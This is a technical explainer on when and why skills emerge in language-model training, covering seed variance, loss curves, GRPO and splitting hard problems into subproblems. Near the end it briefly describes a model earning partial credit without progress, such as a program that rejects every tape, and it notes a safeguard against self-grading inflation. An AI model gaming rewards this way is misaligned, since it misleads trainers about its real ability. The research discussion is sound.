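A carry reaches roughly half of the places above the ones, so a group with 51% carries is little different from a random selection of those digits. The group with 97% carries is much better, but it is the best of many, since POLCA regroups the tokens for every direction. For each direction, POLCA also drops the tokens whose loss rises along it, on average 2,361 of the 5,000. In the second direction it found, one group had 90% carries, which is less impressive than 97% but was not selected as the highest figure across all directions.

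The late breakthroughs also call for some caution, because Kangaslahti and colleagues place a breakthrough at the point where a curve accelerates most, and every curve has such a point, even one that bends gently. They call a breakthrough hidden if this point falls on average after step 1,000, when the overall loss is already flat. The 36% figure therefore shows only when these groups changed fastest. How abruptly they changed has to be judged from the curves themselves, some of which do change sharply.

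They then applied the method to a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 contained at least one group with a simple grammatical description. In one group, the next word was *to* or *from* after the first clause of a sentence. In another direction, the loss fell for noun phrases that rename the noun before them and rose for similar-looking phrases in lists. Such opposite changes partly cancel in the average, which is another reason the overall curve can look smooth while the model changes.

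Unlike the probes that Naidu and colleagues trained to detect carries, POLCA doesn't require a researcher to choose a quantity in advance, although someone still has to recognise what a group has in common. The main obstacle is the amount of computation it needs. The addition experiment recorded the loss every 20 training steps, whereas the public checkpoints of large models are often thousands of steps apart. For now, researchers can look for skills in small models without listing them first, or test for a chosen list of skills in large models.

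### What a published loss curve can't show

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published losses that they had previously kept private, as part of a discussion of whether developers could use loss to decide when to slow down. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of OpenAI's models after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and models have since gone below 0.8. Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

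Each point on these curves is a different finished model, so the curves don't show when abilities emerge during a training run. Pachocki links particular losses to new abilities, including a series of important mathematical results from a model with a loss of about 0.76, but acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, so it provides little evidence about skills such as translation.

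Training after pretraining can add abilities without changing the pretraining loss. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report on Anthropic's figures, lists a loss of 0.279 for both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their scores on an index combining many tests were 130 and 140.5, respectively.

Even during pretraining, models with the same loss can have different skills. When Cheng and colleagues trained models first on either brackets or derivations, the two versions finished with the same perplexity to three decimal places, but their accuracy on the 17 tasks differed by seven points. Learning a rare skill barely changes the average loss. If one token in 100,000 depends on the skill, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 3, the overall loss falls by 0.00003.

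## Why the same skill appears at different times, or never

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can end with nearly the same loss but acquire a skill at very different times, and sometimes one of them never acquires it. So when a skill appears late or never in a single run, the cause may be a missing component, the skill's rarity in the data, or the random seed.

### Ten runs of each model

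*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues) measures how much the timing varies. It uses the training runs from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which extended Pythia to ten seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run has 154 checkpoints, mostly 1,000 steps apart.

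In the main task, the model had to finish a repetition. It saw a string of numbers ending in 9, then the same string without the 9, and had to predict the missing number. A model counted as having acquired the skill if its most probable next token was correct at the final checkpoint. For those models, the researchers looked for the first checkpoint with the correct answer and defined the point of emergence as the midpoint between that checkpoint and the one before it. They searched by repeatedly halving the range of checkpoints, which takes about eight tests instead of 154. This method works only if a model never loses the skill after acquiring it, and they report that none did.

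At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten models at each size acquired the skill. At smaller sizes, models trained from some random seeds never did. Larger models acquired it earlier on average, but the time still varied from seed to seed. In one 410-million-parameter run, the probability of the correct number stayed near zero for most of training and then jumped to about 0.6.

A model size that succeeds ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate as low as about 74%. The same model also acquired the skill at different times when Baherwani and colleagues tried other strings. Their comparison of models that could copy every string includes only seven of the ten largest models.

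They attribute the variation to the random starting parameters. But in these runs the seed also changes how the training text is divided into batches, so data order could be partly responsible. Average scores hide much of the variation. Van der Wal and colleagues found that models of the same size trained with different seeds had similar accuracy on standard tests, but on two of those tests their individual answers agreed only moderately (about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

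### Learning where to look

Baherwani and colleagues propose that the slow step is learning which earlier tokens to attend to. An attention head gives each earlier position a weight and outputs the weighted sum of information from those positions, written *SV*, where *S* contains the weights and *V* the information. To finish a repeated string, one head can attend to the previous token and another to the matching place in the first copy. These patterns are sparse because only a few of the many positions matter.

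To test this, they took the checkpoints just before and just after the skill emerged. They ran the earlier model but replaced *S* in selected heads with the later model's weights, *S*′, leaving everything else unchanged. Replacing the weights in the 16 heads with the largest individual effects recovered most of the difference in the probability of the correct answer. They found the same for repeating a word seen earlier, continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people received something.

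The earlier model therefore already had most of what it needed apart from the attention patterns. The test doesn't explain why the patterns form sooner with one seed than another. Replacing the weights in 16 randomly chosen heads would be a useful control, because the researchers chose the heads in the test for their effect on the answer.

Baherwani and colleagues studied the search for patterns more directly with an artificial task. A one-layer Transformer read 16 random bits and had to produce 16 output bits, each the parity of three input bits. The three bits differed between outputs but stayed fixed throughout training. The loss fell in separate jumps. When the network learned one of the outputs, two heads narrowed their attention to the input bits that determined it.

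When the researchers pushed the attention weights towards the correct bits, the plateaus disappeared and the network learned the task almost immediately. With eight relevant bits per output, the network learned the task in under 1,000 steps with this help, but made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without it. The task was hardest when about half of the bits mattered, which is also when there are the most possible combinations of relevant bits. There are 560 ways to choose three bits from 16, and 12,870 ways to choose eight.

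*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), an essay on this work, compares attention heads to lottery tickets, with larger models holding more of them. This could make larger models learn a skill more reliably. Suppose each head has a 5% chance of finding the right pattern by the end of training, independently of the others. Then all the heads fail 36% of the time in a model with 20 heads, but less than 2% of the time in a model with 80. The first success also tends to come earlier when there are more heads. This fits the result of Singh and colleagues, whose networks formed an induction head later when only one second-layer head was active.

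The Pythia models aren't a proper test of this explanation, because the larger ones also have wider layers. In the artificial task, Baherwani and colleagues kept the total width fixed and divided it among different numbers of heads. More heads helped, even when each was very small. But Barak and colleagues found that widening a network soon stopped making it learn parities faster, and that learning time depended mostly on the starting parameters. Luck at the start of training therefore seems a better description than repeated guessing. The essay also rejects the idea that each step is a coin flip.

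### Results that form two clusters

Earlier work had found large differences between finished models. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the models either mostly failed or did well, with few in between.

As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success. The average rose more gradually as the share of successful models increased. Someone who trained one model of each size could see a sudden jump or a steady improvement, depending on the seeds. The results still formed clusters when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with the highest loss on any token of the answer.

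They found a similar split in a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, one cluster of models scored close to zero and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. When questions made up more than 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or higher. The split was therefore mainly between models that answered in the required format and models that didn't, and is weak evidence of what they knew.

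A third experiment shows that a model without the expected skill may have learned a different rule instead. Small language models had to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler one, moving the first auxiliary verb. On sentences where the two rules give different answers, most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the simpler rule.

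### How an average can hide the jumps

Researchers often average several runs to reduce noise, but if the runs jump at different times, the average curve doesn't match any of them. In this invented example, five runs jump straight from 0% to 100%, one each at 20,000, 40,000, 60,000, 80,000 and 100,000 training steps.

| Training step | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D | Run E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
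| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 50,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 70,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 90,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| 110,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The average rises in a straight line, although each run's score was always either 0 or 100. The average is useful as a measure of the share of runs that have acquired the skill so far, but it doesn't show how gradually a model learns.

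Averaging can also hide whether one skill depends on another. Suppose these numbers describe a component task, and each run acquires the composite task 5,000 steps after the component. The two tasks then have identical averages at every checkpoint in the table. If the composite's five emergence times were assigned to the runs in reverse order, so that run A acquired it last and run E first, the averages would stay the same, but runs D and E would acquire the composite before its component. Distinguishing the two cases requires comparing when each run acquired the component and the composite.

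Average accuracy across runs can even fall while the successful runs improve. In a counting task that Zhao and colleagues tested with 250 seeds per size, average accuracy fell and then rose again as the networks became wider, but accuracy among the successful runs improved steadily. The average dipped because the number of successful runs changed.

### Rare tasks that small models overwrite

A model may lack a skill that others have because of its size, not only because of chance. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that a small model can learn a little from each example of a rare task and then forget it before the next example arrives.

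Their simplest model has one neuron and two tasks, one common and one rare. The neuron's direction is an angle *θ*, where 0 suits the common task perfectly and a right angle suits the rare one. An example of the rare task increases *θ*, and each example of the common task pulls it back. If *θ* is small and the learning rate is *η*, then after *G* common examples

*θ*_G ≈ (1 − 2*η*)^G *θ*₀.

After 10 common examples with *η* = 0.01, the neuron keeps 82% of what it had learned, but after 100 it keeps only 13%. Adding a second neuron removes the conflict because each task can have its own neuron.

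In a larger version with many tasks, Huang and colleagues proved that the best network with *N* units keeps the *N* most useful features. A feature's usefulness is the task's frequency multiplied by how much the feature reduces the loss on that task. The network therefore keeps a rare feature only if it reduces the loss enough to rank among the top *N*. Training ten times longer, for a million steps, didn't help networks learn tasks beyond their capacity. A small network could learn any of these tasks alone, so the obstacle was competition from the other tasks.

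They then trained OLMo language models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text with an artificial task mixed in. They chose 100 random tokens and gave each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens are followed by a word that shows whether the first token's number is smaller. For example, in "address analyze pony", *pony* means "true". In the other task, the third token stands for the sum of the two numbers, modulo 100. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs, half for training and half for testing, so a model can do well on the test pairs only by working out the hidden numbers or something equivalent.

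The frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. At the lowest frequency, a run of 50,000 batches includes about 5,000 examples, an average of one per training pair. Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones did. On modular addition, only larger models trained at higher frequencies went on to answer the test pairs.

Model size had different effects on common and rare tasks. When the comparison task appeared ten or more times per batch, models of all sizes followed roughly the same curve of task loss against general language loss, and the larger ones mainly moved along it faster. When the task appeared only once per batch, the smaller models left this curve one by one, and their task loss levelled off.

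To test the role of forgetting, Huang and colleagues kept the total number of examples fixed but varied the gap between them. One model received one example in every batch, another received ten examples every ten batches, and so on up to 100 every 100 batches. Long gaps led to a higher loss on the task. This supports forgetting as an explanation, but grouping the examples also gives the model fewer separate updates, which could itself slow learning. The artificial networks provide clearer evidence, because in narrow ones the features of the rare task grew stronger after each group of examples and faded almost completely before the next.

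Measurements inside the OLMo models are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues measured how closely the gradient from ordinary text aligned with the gradient for the comparison task in the neurons most important for that task. The average similarity was 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model and almost zero in the 1-billion-parameter one, which they interpret as more interference in the small model. But a positive similarity means that training on ordinary text pushes these neurons partly in the direction that helps the task. The result shows that the two kinds of update overlap, but doesn't by itself show that one erases the other.

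### How many seeds are enough

If a skill appears in a fraction *p* of training runs with different seeds, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^n. For a 95% chance, a researcher needs 5 runs if the skill appears in half of them, 14 if it appears in a fifth, and 29 if it appears in a tenth. The model may still be able to learn a skill that is absent from one run, or even from three.

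Comparing two treatments takes more care, because chance can produce a clear difference between small groups of runs. Suppose a researcher blocks an intermediate goal in three runs and leaves three others alone, and the hard skill appears only in the three normal runs. If blocking had no effect and three of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, this pattern would occur by chance one time in 20. With four runs in each group and four successes, the equivalent pattern would occur one time in 70.

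Small delays take many more runs to detect than large ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a delay, each group needs about 16(*σ*/*δ*)² runs, where *σ* is the usual spread between seeds and *δ* is the delay. Detecting a delay as large as the spread therefore takes about 16 runs per group, and detecting a delay half that size takes about 64.

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) includes an example of how a single run can mislead. Networks with 405,000 parameters learned eight tasks at once, including copying, sorting and arithmetic. In one run, three-digit addition emerged at step 19,500. Freezing the output layer for the first 1,000 steps delayed it to step 33,500, while freezing the input layer brought it forward to step 11,500. With another seed, freezing either layer delayed addition, which undermines the idea that the two layers have opposite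 roles. An unfrozen network of the same size in the main experiment learned addition at step 7,500, so the two unfrozen runs differed by almost as much as the largest apparent effect of freezing. Billa concluded that the freezing experiment gave no reliable causal evidence.

If most seeds would acquire a skill, a run without it needs no special explanation. If no seed acquires it, a researcher can make the task more common in new runs and change nothing else. If the skill then appears, the earlier runs probably had too few examples of the task, and the model didn't need to be taught a separate component first. Replacing attention weights, as Baherwani and colleagues did, can show whether a model lacks only the right attention pattern. That pattern is also a kind of prerequisite, but a test of component tasks might not detect it.

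### Can random timing produce a stable order?

Skills can emerge at random times but in a stable order if they differ enough in difficulty. Suppose two skills emerge on average 40,000 steps apart, and the time of each varies independently between seeds with a standard deviation of 10,000 steps. If the variation follows a bell curve, the skill with the later average comes first in about 0.2% of runs. If the averages are only 5,000 steps apart, it comes first in 36% of runs. A seed that slows down every skill equally changes the times but not the order.

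Billa's networks broadly fit this pattern. The emergence times of hard tasks typically differed by 300 to 3,600 steps across three seeds, but easy tasks generally emerged early and hard ones late. There were exceptions, such as a network with 7.4 million parameters in which one-digit addition, a hard task, emerged at step 1,500, before four-bit parity, which Billa counts as easy, at step 2,800. The order of the hard tasks also varied between runs. Modular arithmetic emerged at step 16,000 in both the main run and the unfrozen run of the freezing experiment, but this was after three-digit addition in one and before it in the other. In the parity task of Baherwani and colleagues, the 16 outputs were about equally difficult, and networks trained with different seeds learned them in different orders.

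For language, *Language acquisition* (Evanson, Lakretz and King, 2023) trained 48 copies of GPT-2, differing only in seed, on a small collection of Wikipedia articles and tested 96 points of grammar and meaning every 100 steps. For the 64 points that all the models learned better than chance, the order in which they learned them had an average correlation of 0.74 between seeds. This is more direct evidence about seeds than the agreement between different models that *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found.

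Evanson and colleagues counted a skill as learned once a model reached 90% of its own final accuracy, on tests where guessing gives 50%. A model that finishes at 55% needs only 49.5% to pass, which an untrained model could achieve. Skills that the models barely learned would therefore tend to be counted as learned early in every run, which could make the order of learning look more stable than it is.

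Difficulty or frequency could also produce a stable order, so researchers still need to check whether a composite task's timing is more closely related to the timing of its components than to the timing of unrelated tasks. Random variation in timing between seeds makes this check easier. If the composite depends on a component, it should also appear late in runs where the component appears unusually late, even after adjusting for runs that are slow on every task.

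The ten-seed Pythia runs make such a test possible without new training. The test would need many examples of each skill, because the timing varies between individual strings. It would also need skills that most seeds eventually acquire, which probably limits it to fairly simple combinations, since the largest of these models has only 410 million parameters. With ten seeds per size, it could detect only strong links between skills.

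## Splitting problems that a language model never solves

A training run can fail to produce a skill because of its random seed or, in reinforcement learning, because the model fails every attempt. Several research groups have tried to solve the second problem by splitting hard problems into parts or giving credit for partly correct answers. Most of them aim to train better models, but their experiments also provide evidence about what a model needs before it can start learning a hard task.

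### Why a group of failures provides no signal

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several attempts at a problem and a program checks each one, for example by comparing the final answer with the known one. A correct attempt earns 1 and any other earns 0. A widely used method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares attempts at the same problem. Attempt *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, receives an advantage of

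*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes an attempt's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. If one of 16 attempts succeeds, it has an advantage of 3.87 and each failure has an advantage of −0.26. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so GRPO sets every advantage to zero and the problem has no effect on the model. The same happens if all 16 succeed.

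| Success rate per attempt | Chance that 16 attempts include both successes and failures |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 20% | 97% |
| 99% | 15% |

A problem that the model solves in 0.1% of attempts provides a signal in about one group out of 63. If a program can check a subproblem separately, and the model solves it in 20% of attempts, 97% of groups provide a signal about the subproblem.

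Groups without a signal are common. *MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b eight attempts at each of about 78,000 mathematics problems. The model solved about 81% of the problems every time, failed every attempt on 6.3%, and had mixed results on only 12.2%.

### How to tell when a model first solves a problem

Whether a model "never" solves a problem depends on how many attempts it gets and how long its answers can be. A model that fails all of 64 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 4.6%. On a harder subset of their problems, Lu and colleagues found that raising the length limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share of problems with no successful attempts from 33.1% to 10.6%.

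Some problems have no correct solution. In *Cog-DRIFT*, Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2026) collected 8,922 mathematics problems that a Qwen model had failed 64 times. They kept only the 958 for which the most common of three answers from GPT-5.4 matched the recorded answer. The discarded problems included incomplete questions and questions about missing figures, but others may have been too hard for GPT-5.4.

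To date the first success, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, test a model repeatedly during training. Let *q*ₜ(*x*) be 1 if at least one attempt at problem *x* succeeds at step *t*, and 0 otherwise. The time to first positive is then

TTFP(*x*) = min{*t* : *q*ₜ(*x*) = 1},

or infinity if no attempt ever succeeds. This is an emergence time with a very low threshold, and luck can produce it without any learning. A model with a constant success rate of 1% solves a problem at least once in 64 attempts about 47% of the time. In two successive tests, it would appear to gain the ability about 25% of the time and to lose it equally often.

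Results from Zhu and colleagues suggest that this matters in practice. They twice continued training Qwen2.5-Math-7B from the same checkpoint, changing only the random sampling, and averaged three runs of each continuation. In the first, 120 training problems went from no successes to at least one, but 116 went from at least one to none. In the second, the figures were about 118 and 103. They consider the first continuation better because it had more first successes, but its net gain was 4 problems, compared with 15 for the second. Counting a problem as solved only after the model solves it in several tests in a row would remove many of these reversals.

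Zhu and colleagues also looked for signs of progress in the failures. On problems the model later solved, its earlier wrong answers tended to show more uncertainty about the next token near the beginning than its wrong answers on problems that stayed unsolved. They used this difference to rank failed attempts and penalise some more than others, which provides a training signal even when the whole group fails. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 80% of the 30 AIME 2024 competition problems, compared with 70% after ordinary GRPO, a difference of three problems. Results with a Llama model were mixed. The method still shows that the signal is missing because of how GRPO works, and that subproblems are only one way to replace it.

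### Partial credit followed by full credit

The clearest case of a sudden rise comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues' *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025). They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game about factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured symbols. A program can remove a symbol from the front and branch on its colour, or add a symbol to the end. Sun and colleagues invented a new text language for these programs so that the model could not have memorised solutions.

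In the main family of puzzles, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence, such as BRRR (blue, red, red, red). A correct program tracks how much of the sequence it has matched and returns to the right earlier state when a symbol doesn't fit. In one failed attempt, the untrained model's program rejected the tape at the first mismatch, so it would have rejected RBRRR. It also omitted the keyword that must introduce each reading step. After training, the model wrote a program for the same puzzle that returned to an earlier state and kept reading.

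There were 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles. Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each. Every program was checked on a set of test tapes.

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 if the program passes every test, otherwise 0 | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Levelled off after about 100 steps, with under 0.01% of programs fully correct |
| Share of tests passed, then 1 or 0 | Under 1% fully correct for about 450 steps after the switch, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

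Before training, the model failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 puzzles. With 12,800 failures, its average success rate could still have been about 0.02%. At that rate, the 768 attempts in a training step would include a success about once every six steps. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that all-or-nothing training could never have worked, although waiting for it to work would take a lot of computing, since a thousand steps took about three days on 16 high-end graphics processors.

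Sun and colleagues found a similar plateau and jump with a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model, and with Qwen3-4B on other tasks. In one task, writing simulations of bouncing balls, the untrained model sometimes succeeded at the easiest versions, so they used the all-or-nothing reward from the start. The score still jumped at around step 200. Partial credit can start the learning, but a sudden rise can happen without it.

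### Why the rise can be sudden

Sun and colleagues call the rise grokking and say that the model discovers the key strategy at that moment. But unlike the networks that grokked modular addition, this model had not already learned its training puzzles, so the delay needs a different explanation.

Steady reinforcement of rare successes may be enough. Suppose that a single number *θ* determines the success rate, *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*θ*)), and training raises the average reward by gradient ascent. Then *θ* grows at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*), and

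d*p*/d*t* = *p*²(1 − *p*)².

If *p* starts at 0.01%, it stays below 1% for 98% of the time it takes to reach 99%. Successes are rare at first, so training has little to reinforce, but each success makes the next more likely. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, changes how fast *p* rises but leaves a similar plateau. A model could therefore improve throughout the 450 steps without suddenly discovering how to solve the problem.

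Another experiment by Sun and colleagues fits this explanation. They saved successful attempts and, when the same puzzle came up again, added at most three of them to the group. The rise then came earlier, as we would expect if the plateau is long because successes are scarce, although the score climbed more slowly afterwards. But the result also fits a sudden discovery that the saved attempts then helped to spread.

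Pooling attempts during the plateau would help distinguish the two. Fifty steps produce 38,400 attempts, enough to expect about 4 successes at a rate of 0.01% and 38 at a rate of 0.1%. A steady rise in successes from one pool to the next would be evidence of gradual reinforcement. Researchers could also check separately when the model starts to write valid code and when its programs start returning to earlier states after a mismatch, because the score for passing tests combines these abilities.

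### Easier tasks that help and easier tasks that don't

A different experiment by Sun and colleagues gives more evidence about which earlier skills matter. They first trained the model on basic puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families, instead of giving partial credit. In one family, the tape had to match a pattern, such as one or more repeats of RBR with an optional B at the end. In the other, the program had to read the tape as a binary number and compare it with a threshold. The two families were about equally hard for existing language models.

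The model learned the sequence puzzles almost completely after training on the pattern puzzles, but its score stayed low after training on the number puzzles. The content of the intermediate task therefore seems to have mattered, since similar difficulty was not enough. This is better evidence than a comparison with no intermediate training, because both models had extra practice in the language. However, Sun and colleagues list only one seed in their settings, so chance could explain some of the difference.

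Even if the difference is real, the success of the pattern puzzles doesn't show that the model built the target skill from smaller skills. "Contains BRRR" is itself a pattern, with anything allowed before and after BRRR, so matching a pattern isn't a component of finding a sequence. The pattern puzzles are closer to a more general version of the target task.

Chen and colleagues made problems easier without splitting them. They put each open question into a series of formats: four answer choices, ten answer choices, then a partly hidden answer. When the model answered correctly in at least half of its attempts, training moved that question to the next format. On a set of problems that had started with no successes in 64 attempts, Qwen3-4B reached 10.1% and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 8.6%, compared with 6.4% and 0% for ordinary GRPO on the open questions. An easier task can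 therefore start the learning just by making some attempts succeed, even if it isn't a step in solving the original problem.

### Four subproblems in one answer

Mathematics problems usually have no set of tests that could provide partial credit. To provide something similar, *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to turn a known solution into four questions of increasing difficulty, the last of which is the original problem. A program can check each answer. The model being trained sees all four questions and answers them in order.

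Jiang and colleagues compare the attempts on each question separately and apply the resulting advantage only to the tokens of that answer, whereas GRPO would give the whole response a single advantage. Credit stops at the first mistake, so a model that gets questions 1, 2 and 4 right earns credit for only the first two. Half of the eight attempts in each group use the original problem without the other questions, because the tests present it that way.

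They trained three models for 300 steps on 1,024 hard competition problems. The table gives the average percentage correct on seven mathematics tests.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Best other baseline | Subproblem method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 14.7 | 15.7 | 16.2 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.4 | 30.9 | 32.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 31.1 | 36.4 | 36.8 | 38.3 |

The other baselines include imitating DeepSeek's solutions and giving the model hints. The gain over GRPO, averaged over five of the tests, is clearest for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which Jiang and colleagues used to find out what caused the gain.

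| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO on the original problems | 40.3 |
| GRPO on all four questions as separate problems | 41.7 |
| Four questions together, credit for the last answer only | 43.9 |
| Four questions together, credit for every correct answer | 41.9 |
| Four questions together, credit up to the first mistake | 44.2 |

The model made nearly all of the gain when it saw the subproblems but earned nothing for solving them. Adding credit for the subproblems solved before the first mistake raised the score by only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. Seeing the subproblems in order probably helps by suggesting a route to the answer, though the model still has to work out the intermediate results itself. Practising the same subproblems separately helped much less. It is also unclear whether a model trained on component skills separately can combine them.

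Jiang and colleagues also proved that GRPO's signal for a problem shrinks at least as fast as the model's success rate on it, and that suitable subproblems keep the signal from disappearing. The proof assumes that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails the earlier subproblems. This result explains why partial credit should help learning start, but partial credit brought only a small gain in this experiment, which suggests that the lack of a signal was not the main obstacle on most of these problems.

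### What curves for separate subtasks measure

If a task has named subtasks, researchers can try to follow each one through training. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that take many actions before earning a reward. In ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory described in text, the six subtasks include breaking the experiment into goals, finding objects and reasoning about the science. FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, has five subtasks.

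The model, another version of Qwen3-4B, grades its own performance on each subtask from 1 to 5 and names the turn that decided the result. These grades divide the reward *R* from the environment. Subtask *k*, with grade *g*ₖ, receives

*r*ₖ = *R*(*g*ₖ − 1) / Σⱼ(*g*ⱼ − 1).

With a reward of 0.4 and grades of 5, 3 and 1, the shares are 0.27, 0.13 and 0. They always add up to *R*, so the model can't increase its reward by grading itself generously. But if every attempt earns zero, every share is zero, so splitting the reward provides no signal. The method also lets the model retry some of its worst attempts after writing down what went wrong, and a successful retry can provide the missing signal.

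The method scored 11.5 percentage points higher than GRPO on ScienceWorld and 9.8 points higher on FrozenLake. It showed no clear gain on HotpotQA, where questions are answered from several documents, or on a longer research task. The gains combine the effects of retries and of splitting the reward. Their error margins account for the choice of test problems but not for differences between seeds.

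Terzolo and colleagues plot how much each subtask's grade improves between a failed attempt and its retry. On ScienceWorld, the improvement in scientific reasoning became the most important around step 200. They interpret this as a sign that the model had by then learned to handle the environment. On FrozenLake, the improvement in spotting dead ends rose sharply near the end of training.

These curves don't show when the model acquired each skill. A larger improvement on retry could mean that the retries got better, that the first attempts got worse, or that different kinds of attempt were now failing. The model that assigns the grades also changes during training. Another set of curves shows the turn that decided each subtask, ranging from about turn 2 for setting goals to turns 11–13 for scientific reasoning. This is the order of events within an attempt, which may differ from the order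 in which the model learned the skills. To find when each skill emerged, researchers would need to test every checkpoint on a fixed set of problems for each subtask, with a fixed grader.

### New abilities and more frequent successes

Training may raise a model's average score only by making it succeed more often at problems it could already solve occasionally, so a higher score doesn't by itself show that a new ability has emerged. One way to check is to allow the model many attempts at each problem. We can calculate the average share of problems solved on three hard tests (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and IMO-Bench) from Jiang and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B-Base.

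| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 40.5% |
| GRPO | 9.8% | 36.8% |
| Subproblem method | 13.5% | 41.4% |
| Imitating DeepSeek's solutions | 9.2% | 48.6% |

The subproblem method raised the model's success rate on a single attempt by nearly three quarters, but with 64 attempts per problem, the model solved hardly more problems than before training. The method is useful for training, but this result is weak evidence of emergence. Sun and colleagues found stronger evidence, because their model went from no successes in 128 attempts to solving nearly every puzzle.

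Even a model that fails every attempt at a problem may have most of the skills it needs. Lu and colleagues took 98 mathematics problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed on every attempt without running out of space. For each problem, they had another model write one simpler subproblem based on a correct solution. They then put the subproblem and its worked solution in the prompt, and a language model checked that the added text did not reveal the original problem's answer. With this help, gpt-oss-120b solved 78 of the 98 problems at least once, and 46.9% of its attempts were correct.

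A model that fails a problem eight times will sometimes solve it on another try, so this result needs a comparison. Lu and colleagues don't report retesting the 98 problems without help, but they retested about 1,250 other problems that the model had failed eight times, and it solved 9.5% of them at least once. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain 78 successes out of 98. A worked solution to an unrelated problem would be a better control, because it would show whether the content of the subproblem mattered.

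The parameters did not change in this test, so the model must already have been able to carry out most of the solution once the prompt pointed to the right method. Park and colleagues found something similar in image generators, which could produce combinations of features before ordinary prompts elicited them. If the model later learns to solve such problems without help, training may mainly have taught it when to use skills it already had.

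Lu and colleagues also developed a training method in which they split hard problems into simpler ones, wrote new variants of these, and combined the variants into new problems of suitable difficulty. Training on the new problems raised gpt-oss-120b's average on eight mathematics tests from 61.2% to 69.8%, with answers limited to 16,000 tokens. In a separate comparison with a 32,000-token limit, the gain was only 1.5 points, so much of the improvement on these tests may have come from reaching answers in fewer tokens. On 47 harder competition problems, however, the gain at the longer limit was 10.9 points.

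The trained model solved 25.0% of the roughly 1,250 hard problems at least once, compared with 9.5% for the untrained model. A model trained on variants that another model wrote directly, without splitting the problems, solved 23.2%, so most of the improvement on these problems did not depend on splitting them.

### Partial credit without progress

A model can learn to collect partial credit without getting closer to solving the full task. In the sequence puzzles, a program that rejects every tape passes every test where rejection is the right answer. It earns some reward without looking for the sequence.

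Sun and colleagues found a harder family of puzzles on which partial credit failed. The program had to put a given sequence, such as BR, at the front of the tape, but could add symbols only at the end. One solution is to add a yellow marker followed by BR, move the original symbols one by one from the front to the end, and then remove the marker. A program that just adds BR at the end is correct when the tape is empty or already consists of repeated BRs, but it does almost none of these steps. In training, the share of tests passed rose slightly and then levelled off, and no program passed them all.

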